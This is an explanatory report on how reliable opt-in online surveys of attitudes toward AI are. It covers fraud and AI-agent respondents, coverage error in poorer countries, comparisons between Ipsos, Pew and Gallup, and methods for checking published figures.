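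Prolific paid for Gordon's study and employs two of its authors, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. The study's detector correctly classified all 125 test surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by humans. Westwood objects that outsiders can't check this result, because Prolific has not released the tool. Gordon's and Zhang's rates may still be compatible, because Gordon's detector looks for software operating the survey, while Zhang's tests also catch some people who take shortcuts, and Gordon's team recruited only people with good records. Most likely, fully automated respondents were rare on most platforms in early 2026, and people answering with some help from AI were more common.

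Surveys without a panel are more exposed to false responses. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey on foot care that researchers advertised openly in September 2025, expecting about 60 responses. After three weeks they had 32. In the fourth week the total rose to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had written most of the responses.

### Panel companies' checks

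The companies' best argument is that passing one survey is much easier than remaining undetected in a panel. Rothschild and colleagues point out that a false member would need a believable account history and would have to avoid leaving patterns across many surveys. In *Solving the existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Verasight says it requires members of its American panel to have a phone number from a major US carrier, details that match public records, a steady location, and answers that don't change implausibly between surveys. YouGov tracks each member over time and says that under 1 percent of its British panel now fails its tests. In *The AI agent debate in online research*, Bradley (2026), Prolific's chief executive, cites identity checks and a promise to refund double the cost of any response from an AI agent.

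Zhang and colleagues partly support this. They examined how the platforms with low failure rates enrol people and concluded that the procedures seem to rule out launching many agents at once. Outside evidence is otherwise scarce. Langer's firm asked providers for records of how their checks had performed and was still waiting in May 2026. One sales representative said that checks typically remove 3 percent of respondents, but in Langer's experience elsewhere they removed 15 percent or more.

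Careless or dishonest people may be a bigger problem than software. Gordon and colleagues compared direct panels, which a company recruits and runs itself, with online marketplaces and hybrids of the two. On nearly every measure, human answers were best on direct panels and worst on marketplaces, and the difference was several times larger than the effect of AI. Bradley adds that, at a strict quality threshold, a usable respondent cost $8.26 from a direct panel and $74.43 from a marketplace. Prolific sells a direct panel, so it benefits from this finding. YouGov's panel is also direct, but the churchgoing survey still failed.

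Stricter checks can also exclude real people. More than 16 percent of the people whom Zhang and colleagues tested in person failed some of the discarded tests. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) proposes recruiting broadly and then keeping only the people who gave good answers in a first study. That suits laboratory-style experiments, but in an opinion survey it adds another round of selection and could well remove people with little schooling, whom panels already lack. AAPOR's disclosure rules call for pollsters to describe their quality checks, but readers can see how many people were dropped only if the pollster gives the number.

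### Surveys about AI, and panels in poorer countries

People who use AI to answer surveys probably think better of AI than other people do. Zhang and colleagues found direct support for this when they asked respondents how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI. Those who failed the AI-detection tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. On Mechanical Turk, the average fell from 2.33 to 1.22 once the researchers removed the flagged answers. No comparable measurement exists for broader questions, such as whether AI has more benefits than drawbacks, so any effect there is conjecture.

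Many genuine respondents get help from AI. Zulkey (2024), writing for Stanford's business school, reported that about a third of online survey takers said they had used tools such as ChatGPT to answer questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot in which 45 percent of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. These rates probably overstate the risk to global AI surveys, which consist mostly of tick-box questions, where pasting saves no effort.

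False respondents can't explain the largest anomalies in AI surveys. In the Ipsos survey for Google, 83 percent of Indian respondents said they had used generative AI, while Microsoft estimated that about 20 percent of Indians online had. If genuine respondents matched that estimate and every false one claimed to use AI, 79 percent of the sample would have to be false, far more than on any platform in these studies.

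Any claim that fraud is worse on panels in poorer countries is largely guesswork, because Zhang's and Gordon's teams give their rates by platform, not by country. People who lie about where they live may mostly claim to be in rich countries, where surveys presumably pay more. But YouGov's account implies more fraud wherever genuine members are scarce, as they are among most older, rural and less educated people in countries with low internet use. If 20 false accounts pose as people over 65, they make up 2 percent of that group when it has 980 genuine respondents but 25 percent when it has 60. In the smaller group, weighting then counts each false account several times. Verasight's checks against voter files and car ownership would also be hard to copy in countries without such records.

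Face-to-face surveys in these countries avoid most of the problem. *Public opinion trends in American society* (2026) describes bogus and AI respondents as virtually nonexistent in face-to-face surveys, although interviewers sometimes invent interviews.

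## Trends, country rankings and experiments in opt-in samples

Even if the percentages published from opt-in panels are wrong, defenders of the panels can argue that the differences between those percentages are accurate. If a panel overstates excitement about AI by 20 points every year, subtracting one year's figure from the next removes the error. If it overstates excitement by 20 points in every country, the ranking of countries is still correct. And if a researcher splits a sample at random and shows each half a different message, both halves contain the same sort of volunteers, so any gap between their answers should come from the message.

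### Changes over time

The measured change between two survey rounds equals the true change in opinion plus any change in the survey's error. Even a large error does not distort the trend if it stays constant.

In the invented country from the earlier sections, 40 percent of adults are online. Of these, 70 percent approve of AI, compared with 40 percent of offline adults. Suppose that another 10 percent of adults get internet access, that their views are typical of offline people, and that nobody changes their mind. Approval among online adults drops to 64 percent because the newcomers are less keen on AI. An online survey would report a 6-point fall, although national approval is still 52 percent. This false trend appears even though the survey's estimate of national approval has become more accurate, with its error shrinking from 18 points to 12.

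Panels also change as members come and go. Callegaro, Villar and colleagues (2014), in *A critical review of studies investigating the quality of data*, describe a 2008 test of 17 American panels that asked people about a new soup. Half of those who had joined within the past three months said they would recommend it, compared with 37 percent of those who had belonged for three years or more. Another study asked the same members the same questions a year apart, and long-standing members hardly changed their answers. The likely explanation is that enthusiastic members leave sooner rather than lose their enthusiasm. If a panel's share of new members rose from 20 to 50 percent and everyone else was long-standing, support for the soup would rise by about 4 points. A recruitment drive could plausibly have a similar effect on surveys about AI products, which are also new.

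Changing panel suppliers could have a larger effect. In the same test, the share of people likely to buy the soup ranged from 32 to 53 percent across panels. Callegaro and colleagues conclude from this and similar studies that panels "are not interchangeable". Fraud can also distort trends. In the withdrawn churchgoing study, false respondents in the second survey helped create an apparent revival.

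### Ipsos's figures for 2025 and 2026

Chance also moves the figures from one round to the next. Ipsos gives a credibility interval of 5.0 points for 500 respondents and 3.5 points for 1,000. The interval for a change between two rounds is the square root of the sum of their squared intervals. A change therefore has to exceed about 7 points to stand out from chance with 500 people in each round, and about 5 points with 1,000.

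Ipsos (2025) interviewed about 500 people in South Africa and about 1,000 each in Germany and Britain. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of South Africans who said AI products and services made them excited rose 7 points from 61 percent, a change right at the threshold for statistical significance. When a pollster compares about 30 countries, one or two will cross that threshold by chance even if opinion hasn't changed anywhere, so this rise alone is weak evidence. It is a little more convincing because the South African figure stayed between 59 and 61 percent in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

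Excitement fell by 8 points in both Germany and Britain, well beyond the 5-point threshold. It had stayed between 43 and 46 percent in Germany over the previous three rounds, but had already fallen from 42 to 37 percent in Britain. Most people in both countries are online, so newcomers to the internet can't explain the drops. A change in how Ipsos recruits could, but a real fall in excitement seems more likely.

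India and China have no comparable figure for 2025. Ipsos didn't survey China that year. In India it interviewed about 2,200 people, roughly 1,800 of them face to face, and the sample represented the better-off classes in cities and towns. The 2026 survey was online. The share of Indian respondents who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products was 67 percent in 2025 and 80 percent in 2026, but it is impossible to tell how much of that 13-point difference is due to the new method.

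Ipsos's average for the same question hardly changed, from 56 percent across 30 countries in 2025 to 55 percent across 32 in 2026. Without China and India, the 2026 average would be about 53 percent, while the 2025 average without India would still be about 56. Part of that gap comes from New Zealand, which was only in the 2026 survey. Even so, the average for the other countries probably fell slightly.

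Stanford HAI highlights a rise from 55 to 59 percent between 2024 and 2025, but this is also hard to reproduce. Ipsos's own report gives 56 percent for 2025, which matches the average of its 30 national figures. The same 30 countries averaged about 54 percent in 2024, so the rise was closer to 2 points than to 4.

An opt-in trend can be checked in the United States, where Pew has asked a random panel about AI every year since 2021. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited jumped from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023. It has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since, and was 52 percent in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults (Pew Research Center, 2026). In the Ipsos survey, the share of Americans who said AI products made them nervous was 63 percent in 2023 and 64 percent in both 2024 and 2025. Both series show American unease levelling off at about the same time, even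 though Ipsos relied on volunteers. This is good evidence for defenders of opt-in panels, but a flat trend is easy to reproduce and few Americans are offline. No similar random series exists for India or Nigeria, where the online population is changing faster.

### Which countries are keenest on AI

A ranking is correct only if the errors are similar across countries or small compared with the differences between them. Under the coverage formula, there is little reason to expect similar errors when the offline share differs so much between countries.

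In 2026, Ipsos found the most excitement about AI in China, India, Thailand and Indonesia. Of these, Pew surveyed only India and Indonesia, and neither was above its 25-country median. Poushter and colleagues report that 16 percent of Indians and 14 percent of Indonesians were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life in 2025, compared with a median of 16 percent.

This comparison is unfair to Ipsos because Pew offers a middle answer, which 42 percent chose in the median country. The AI Monitor asks about excitement and nervousness separately, so someone can agree with both. The last column of the table again leaves out Pew respondents who chose the middle answer or gave no answer. The Ipsos figures come from spring 2025, when Pew was also interviewing.

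| Country | Excited (Ipsos) | Nervous (Ipsos) | Mainly excited (Pew) | Mainly concerned (Pew) | Excited, as a share of those who leaned either way (Pew) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 80% | 43% | 14% | 32% | 30% |
| South Korea | 69% | 40% | 22% | 16% | 58% |
| Mexico | 65% | 54% | 13% | 35% | 27% |
| India | 65% | 65% | 16% | 19% | 46% |
| Brazil | 57% | 46% | 10% | 48% | 17% |
| United States | 38% | 64% | 10% | 50% | 17% |
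| Sweden | 34% | 55% | 22% | 31% | 42% |
| Canada | 31% | 64% | 9% | 45% | 17% |

South Korea is positive in both surveys, and the United States and Canada are wary in both. India looks much more positive on the adjusted measure because so few Indians were mainly concerned. India's result provides little evidence that opt-in panels are accurate, though, because Ipsos interviewed most of its 2025 Indian sample face to face.

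Indonesia was the most excited country in the Ipsos survey but only middling in Pew's, even after the adjustment. Ipsos also reports that people in Asia and Latin America are on average more excited about AI products, but in Pew's survey Brazilians were about as wary as Americans. Ipsos's warning about "connected" samples applies to Brazil, Mexico and Indonesia, which fits the idea that volunteers there are unusually keen on AI.

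The absence of offline people from opt-in panels can't explain every disagreement between the rankings. Nearly all Swedes are online, yet Sweden was near the bottom of the Ipsos ranking and tied with South Korea for second in Pew's. Perhaps Swedes dislike AI products more than AI in daily life, or perhaps Swedish volunteers are unusual in some other way.

Across the 21 countries in both surveys, the rank correlation between Ipsos's excitement figures and Pew's is about 0.27, where 1 means the two lists have the same order and about 0 means their orders are unrelated. Using the adjusted Pew measure raises it to 0.44. Subtracting Ipsos's nervousness figure from its excitement figure, which should cancel out any national habit of agreeing with statements, gives 0.42. The two surveys therefore agree somewhat about which countries are more enthusiastic about AI, but not well enough to support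 a detailed ranking. At the top of the Ipsos list, excitement in 2025 was 80 percent in Indonesia, 79 percent in Thailand and 77 percent in Malaysia. With about 500 respondents in each country, these differences are too small to rank the three reliably.

### Experiments

The case for opt-in samples is most convincing for experiments. When a researcher randomly assigns respondents to two versions of a question, both groups have the same biases, which cancel when the researcher subtracts one group's average from the other's.

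The political scientists who recruited volunteers through Facebook tested this in Kenya and Indonesia with a classic experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Respondents imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and choose between two programmes, one with a certain outcome and one that is a gamble. Half read how many people each programme would save, and half read how many would die. The descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but people tend to choose the certain outcome when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

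The Facebook volunteers in both countries mostly behaved in the same way. After weighting, however, the Indonesian group that read about deaths no longer preferred the gamble. This happened because respondents over 50 answered differently from younger ones, and the researchers had recruited few of them, and none in many areas, so weighting magnified the answers of a few unusual respondents. The weights were meant to improve national percentages, but they distorted the experiment's result, which matched the usual finding without them.

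The cancellation also depends on the message affecting everyone about equally. Suppose that in the invented country a short text about AI in medicine raises approval by 10 points among online people but by only 2 points among offline people, who find it harder to picture what the text describes. An online experiment would find a 10-point effect, but the effect on the whole country would be 5.2 points (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2). As in the coverage formula, the error is the offline share times the difference in effects.

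Callegaro and colleagues found only a few studies that ran the same experiment on volunteers and on random samples. In one, asking people about "being a voter" instead of "voting" raised turnout by about 10 points among Stanford students and by nearly as much in a random American panel. In others, changes in question wording had equal effects in both kinds of sample. But there was no obvious reason for these treatments to affect different people differently, so the experiments were fairly easy tests of whether volunteers respond like random samples. Comparisons between students and other adults, neither group chosen at random, are less reassuring. A summary of 30 meta-analyses found many effects that vanished or reversed from one group to the other.

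Results from experiments about AI are probably harder to generalise than those from the disease problem, because people's reactions may depend on how familiar they are with technology. Volunteers are unusually familiar with it. In a British comparison that Callegaro and colleagues describe, a panel overestimated the share of people who use the internet in their free time by 29 points, even after adjustment for demographics. Volunteers' reactions to a description of a future AI system may therefore be a poor guide to how someone who has never used a chatbot would react.

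### Relationships between answers

Researchers also use opt-in surveys to study associations, such as whether younger people or graduates are keener on AI. The evidence for this use is more mixed than for experiments, because these studies lack the random assignment that helps protect experiments from the effects of self-selection.

In the 2005 British Election Study, political scientists compared a face-to-face random sample with a YouGov sample. They used 16 characteristics to predict who voted, and 5 of the model's 21 estimated relationships differed significantly between the samples. For party choice, 5 of 27 did. Most relationships were therefore similar, but some pointed in opposite directions. For example, older people were less likely to vote Labour in the random sample but more likely to in the YouGov sample.

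An American comparison using data from the 2000 election was less favourable to volunteers. When researchers predicted how people had voted from one characteristic at a time, 12 of 26 relationships differed significantly between the samples, and weighting didn't reduce the differences. In a third study, researchers examined how 10 attitudes correlated with people's intention to return their US census form. Nine correlated in the same direction in both samples and one reversed, and the correlations were generally stronger among the volunteers. All three studies compared online answers with interviews, so some of the differences may come from the presence of an interviewer.

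Newer research hasn't resolved the question. In German tests, Rohr and colleagues found that opt-in surveys did better on relationships between variables than on single percentages, but Langer lists six studies, including theirs, in which associations sometimes differed between opt-in and random samples. For attitudes toward AI, the relationship with age calls for the most caution. Older people who join online panels are probably more comfortable with technology than others their age, so an opt-in survey is likely to understate how much more wary of AI older people are than younger ones.

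## Ways to check an opt-in estimate

Every check on an opt-in survey needs something from outside the panel, such as interviews with people it can't reach, official figures or an explicit assumption about what the missing people think. The strongest check is to ask a random sample the same questions about AI, and the weakest is to calculate how an assumption about the missing people would change the estimate.

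### The same questions for a random sample

In a parallel survey, researchers ask a random sample of adults the same questions during the same weeks. They also ask whether each person uses the internet, which lets them separate self-selection error from coverage error. In the invented country, 75 percent of panel members approve of AI. A random sample would find about 70 percent approval among people online and 52 percent among all adults, so the researchers could attribute 5 points of the error to self-selection and 18 to coverage.

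The random sample can be fairly small. Neighbours tend to think alike, so interviewing people in clusters of nearby homes makes the results less precise. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) gives an example in which clusters of ten multiply the variance by 1.9. On that basis, 300 face-to-face interviews have a margin of error of about 8 points. Comparing them with 1,000 opt-in answers would reveal errors of about 9 points or more, including the invented panel's 23-point error but not a 5-point one.

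The main obstacle is the cost of sending interviewers to people's homes in every country. Buying space in an existing survey is cheaper. Afrobarometer (2026), a network that interviews random samples of African adults face to face, started a new round in July and hopes to cover up to 40 countries by the end of 2027. It hasn't announced AI as a new theme, and it has shortened its questionnaire to reduce the burden on respondents, so space may be hard to get. Researchers would probably learn more about African opinion of AI from even two questions in this survey than from the existing online surveys.

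A parallel survey won't reveal faults that both surveys share, such as a question that people misunderstand in the same way. It also mixes differences between the people surveyed with differences between answering on a screen and answering to an interviewer. Interviewers can reduce this problem by handing respondents a tablet for the AI questions, though people who can't read would still need help.

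### Panels that include people offline

A probability panel that includes people who were offline when they joined can serve as a permanent parallel survey. *The Long-Term Impact of Different Offline Population Inclusion Strategies* (Cornesse and Schaurer, 2021) compared two German examples over two years. The German Internet Panel gave offline recruits a computer or tablet and an internet connection. The GESIS Panel mailed paper questionnaires to offline members and to internet users who didn't want to answer online.

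Including people who were offline made both panels more accurate. The improvement was especially large in the GESIS Panel when the postal group also included reluctant internet users. This matters for AI surveys because opt-in panels miss both groups.

In 2014, 18.0 percent of eligible offline people joined the German Internet Panel, compared with 50.4 percent of those online. If the same rates applied in a country where half of adults are offline, about 26 percent of the panel would be offline recruits. The pollster would have to count each of them as nearly two people, but would at least have answers from offline people, which an opt-in panel never has.

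Probability-based panels are expensive to run. The GESIS Panel encloses €5 with each invitation, whether or not the member replies. With six surveys a year, that is €30 per member annually, before recruitment and postage. Many countries have no such panel, and researchers who looked for one in Latin America found none.

Supplying equipment may also change the people who receive it. Someone who gets a tablet to answer surveys can start using a chatbot the same week, and after a year may no longer think like people who are still offline. Paper questionnaires avoid this but require members to read and write. Neither approach makes much difference where few people are offline. Cornesse and Schaurer cite a study of a Dutch panel in which adding offline members didn't change the conclusions about family, politics or employment.

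### Telephone interviews with people offline

A pollster who already has an online sample can telephone random numbers, ask whether the person uses the internet, and interview only those who don't. The national estimate is the average of the two groups' results, weighted by each group's share of adults. Offline people are easy to find where there are many of them. If 60 percent of adults are offline, about three in five people who answer the screening question will qualify, but if 7 percent are offline, the pollster has to screen about 14 people for each interview.

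This method detects most of the coverage error but misses offline people without phones. Suppose that two-thirds of offline adults in the invented country have a phone, and that 45 percent of those with phones approve of AI, compared with 30 percent of those without. The combined estimate would be 55 percent, 3 points too high instead of 18. Self-selection among the online volunteers would still distort the result.

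Collins and colleagues found that people who answer the phone also tend to be better educated. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Can remote survey methods yield representative samples in LMICs?* (2024), a summary of their tests, advises researchers to compare remote samples with trusted national data and to design the weights around the outcome they want to measure. For attitudes toward AI, that would mean weighting by traits such as internet use and schooling as well as age and sex.

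Another way to learn about people offline is to ask online respondents about them. For *Fertility Measurement in Data-Constrained Settings* (2026), Donzowa, Perrotta and colleagues recruited people in Senegal through Facebook adverts and asked about those they regularly talked or ate with, including people who weren't on Facebook. Their estimate of total fertility was reasonably close to a national household survey's. But their estimates were too low for women aged 15 to 24 and too high for those aged 35 to 49, so part of the accuracy came from errors that cancelled out. The people respondents described also resembled them in age, sex and education. A respondent could report whether a cousin uses a chatbot, but would mostly have to guess what the cousin thinks of AI.

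### Blending a random sample with volunteers

Some pollsters combine a random sample with a cheaper opt-in sample. NORC, which runs AP VoteCast with the Associated Press, calls its version TrueNorth. NORC's *AmeriSpeak Teen Omnibus* describes how TrueNorth worked in a survey of American teenagers in the summer of 2025.

1. NORC invited 1,444 teenagers from its randomly recruited panel, and 723 completed the survey.
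2. It bought another 304 interviews from an opt-in company, Prodege, with quotas for age, sex, race and ethnicity.
3. It raked both samples to official figures for those traits, region and parents' education.
4. It used a model to estimate the bias in the opt-in sample and adjusted the volunteers' weights. The model uses small area estimation, which improves figures for small groups by drawing on data about similar groups, much as MRP does.
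5. It analysed the two samples together.

The random sample shows where the volunteers differ from it, and the volunteers add interviews at lower cost. The gain in precision can be modest, though. NORC reports a margin of error of 4.43 points for the combined sample of 1,027 respondents, the same as a simple random sample of about 490 people would give.

Blending can't correct errors that the two samples share. Both groups of teenagers answered on the web and in English, so the survey missed teenagers who couldn't. NORC's main panel lets households without internet access answer by telephone. For a survey of Nigeria or India, a blend would help only if the random sample included offline people. That sample would then be a parallel survey, and the pollster could publish both sets of results before blending them.

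### Benchmark questions inside the survey

A pollster can check an opt-in sample by asking about home ownership, household size or smoking, leaving these answers out of the quotas and weights, and comparing them with official figures. A few such questions take only a minute or two of each respondent's time. A question to which almost nobody can truthfully say yes would also help to catch people who tick yes to everything.

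Comparing a panel's answers with official figures can expose a bad sample but can't prove that a sample is good. In an Australian test, the panel with the most accurate background figures was the least accurate on health. For AI surveys, the value of this check depends on choosing questions closely related to attitudes toward AI, such as how often people go online or whether they own a smartphone. Where a country has no recent official figures on these, a pollster could use a question from a good random survey instead. For example, if 32 percent of Nigerians told Pew's interviewers that they had heard nothing about AI, an online company could ask its Nigerian members the same question in the same words and publish the difference.

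### How different the missing people would have to be

A sensitivity analysis doesn't detect any error. It shows how much error a finding could survive. If *w* is the share of adults offline and *O* is the approval rate among people online, a national majority approves as long as the approval rate among offline people is above

(50 − (1 − *w*) × *O*) / *w*

The AI Monitor found that 80 percent of Indian respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, and the Ipsos survey for Google found that 80 percent of Nigerian respondents were mainly excited about AI. About 29 percent of Indians and 61 percent of Nigerians are offline. The table shows what share of offline people would have to agree with these respondents for half of each country to agree. The lower rows allow for the possibility that volunteers are keener on AI than other people online.

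| True share among everyone online | Offline Indians who must agree | Offline Nigerians who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, as surveyed | None | 31% |
| 70% | 1% | 37% |
| 60% | 26% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

The headline figures for India and Nigeria are identical, but the finding of a majority is much more secure in India. There would still be a majority in India even if the panel overstated agreement among people online by 10 points and almost nobody offline agreed. In Nigeria, a majority depends on how many people offline agree, even if the online figure is accurate.

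Pollsters could publish this calculation for every country at almost no cost. It works best for simple claims, such as "most people approve." A claim that India is 5 points ahead of Indonesia would fail almost any reasonable test, because small differences in the opinions of people who are offline could reverse it.

### Gallup's 2026 World Poll

The most relevant test now under way is Gallup's 2026 World Poll, which includes AI questions developed with Microsoft and will cover more than 140 countries. To prepare, Gallup held 48 cognitive interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain in late 2025, in which participants explained how they understood draft questions and arrived at their answers.

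Lau and Nugroho report that people generally took "AI" to mean chatbots and often left out search tools and smart home devices. Some South Africans used "ChatGPT" as a name for any AI. An abstract definition, about computers doing things that usually need human thinking, confused people more than it helped. Pew's similar description of AI as learning tasks that humans typically do may have confused some of its respondents too. Gallup's final definition lists common uses, such as writing text and answering questions, and names tools familiar in each country.

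Gallup also tried asking whether AI made people feel more hopeful or more worried about the future. Many participants refused to choose. One Indian woman put herself at 70 percent hopeful and 30 percent worried, and a South African who called ChatGPT the fifteenth employee of his company was also afraid that it would kill people because it knew their weaknesses. Gallup therefore used a separate yes-or-no question for each feeling in the final questionnaire.

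In 48 interviews, many people who had never used AI still gave reasoned answers. One Indian nonuser explained that AI tools improve as they receive more training data. This weakens one argument for online panels, that only users' opinions are worth measuring. The interviews can't show how common such nonusers are, though, and Gallup plans to keep checking how well nonusers understand the questions. Gallup doesn't ask people who have never heard of AI about their attitudes toward it, which avoids recording opinions invented on the spot.

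Gallup published the first results in September 2026. They cover 37 countries, not yet including India, Australia or Malaysia, with about 1,000 people interviewed in each country between April and July, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026). Positive feelings outweighed negative ones in 34 countries. The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine, according to Gault's *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (2026). Begeek adds that curiosity was by far the most common feeling. If Gallup counts curiosity as positive, as it seems to, the result is weaker evidence of approval than it sounds.

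Gault also writes that a median of 43 percent used AI daily, but this is probably the share who had ever used it. ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026) reports that an average of 57 percent had never used AI, and that even in Singapore, which had the highest share of daily users, the figure was only 46 percent.

A median of 81 percent of adults had heard of AI tools. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 25 countries, most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. That isn't always a majority of all adults. If 81 percent have heard of AI and 60 percent of those are optimistic, the optimists are about 49 percent of all adults.

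These results already allow some rough comparisons with opt-in surveys. In Canada, where few people are offline, 64 percent of adults who had heard of AI told Gallup that it worried them, and 64 percent of Ipsos's volunteers said in 2025 that AI products made them nervous. The questions differ, so the exact match is luck, but it fits the view that opt-in panels do reasonably well in such countries. About 90 percent of people in China reported positive feelings, among the highest shares in the study, but Gallup used opt-in panels there in 2023 and 2025. If it did so again in 2026, this result is also an opt-in estimate and can't be used to check the others.

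A proper test would require an online company to ask its own panel Gallup's exact questions in the same countries. The results would still apply mainly to today's chatbots, since that is how Gallup defines AI. Measuring attitudes toward systems more capable than people would take separate questions.

### Weaknesses of random samples

A random sample is a good benchmark only if enough of the people selected respond. The World Risk Poll's median response rates vary greatly between regions.

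| Region | Main method | Median response rate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Africa | Face to face | 73% |
| Central and Western Africa | Face to face | 70% |
| Southern Asia | Face to face | 65% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Face to face | 31% |
| Northern America | Telephone | 12% |
| Eastern Asia, without China | Mostly telephone | 4% |
| Northern and Western Europe | Telephone | 3% |

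Random-sample surveys have their highest response rates in many of the regions where online panels leave out the most people. In Western Europe, where nearly everyone is online, the random-sample survey is a weaker benchmark because 97 percent of the people it selects don't take part. A disagreement between an opt-in survey and Gallup's random-sample survey is therefore stronger evidence against the opt-in survey in Nigeria than in Germany.

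Panels lose people at every stage. In NORC's survey of teenagers, 26.3 percent of households joined the panel, 78 percent of those stayed, and 50.1 percent of the teenagers invited completed the questionnaire. Multiplying these gives a cumulative response rate of 10.3 percent. Pew's American panel has a cumulative rate of about 3 percent, so Pew also depends on weighting to make up for the roughly 97 percent of selected people who don't take part. A low response rate doesn't prove a survey is inaccurate. In Pew's test, the random panels had less than half the average error of the opt-in samples.

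Probability-based online panels also have errors that aren't negligible. *Data Quality in Estimates from Probability-Based Online Panels* (Ivanovska, Bosnjak and Vehovar, 2026) combined 44 studies from 12 countries, more than half of them American. On average, the panels' estimates differed from the benchmarks by 23 percent of the benchmark's value, which would be 4 or 5 percentage points if the true figure were 20 percent. The errors were larger on sensitive questions.

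Face-to-face surveys have gaps too. Gallup may leave out areas that are unsafe or that interviewers can reach only on foot, by animal or by small boat. Innovations for Poverty Action found that even samples recruited in person underrepresented people without a basic education by 10 points. Telephone surveys miss adults who have no phone.

People may also answer cautiously when an interviewer is listening. In Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and several other countries, Gallup didn't ask how much people think the government cares about them. A question about trusting the government to regulate AI is milder, but some people may still answer it more frankly on a screen than to a stranger.

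People in random samples can also decline to answer, and Pew Research Center found that in several countries, people who go online less often were more likely to decline. A random sample can therefore include offline people but still miss their opinions.

A larger problem is that attitudes have no benchmark, because the answer depends partly on the question. In September 2026, Gallup and Pew each published a survey of 37 countries. Diego-Rosell summarizes Gallup's results as showing more optimism than concern, while Lippert reports that people are pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs and inequality. Both can be right, since people can be curious about chatbots and still expect them to eliminate jobs. The best available substitute for a benchmark is agreement between surveys that use different methods and so are unlikely to share errors.

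### A checklist for published figures

1. Find out how the survey found its respondents. If the publisher doesn't say, assume that they were online volunteers.
2. Look up the share of people who are offline in the country, and multiply it by a plausible gap in opinion. If 40 percent are offline and the gap could be 20 points, the figure could be off by 8 points before any other error.
3. Check whether the percentage covers all adults, internet users or only people who have heard of AI.
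4. Read the exact question, including whether it offered a middle answer or "don't know".
5. If the figure is "global", see which countries are missing and whether India counts for more than Singapore.
6. For a change over time, check that the countries, the panel suppliers and the interview method stayed the same.
7. Look for a random-sample survey on a similar question in the same country, and trust the direction of opinion more if both agree.
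8. Ask whether respondents were thinking of chatbots or of more capable future systems, and don't use an answer about one as evidence about the other.
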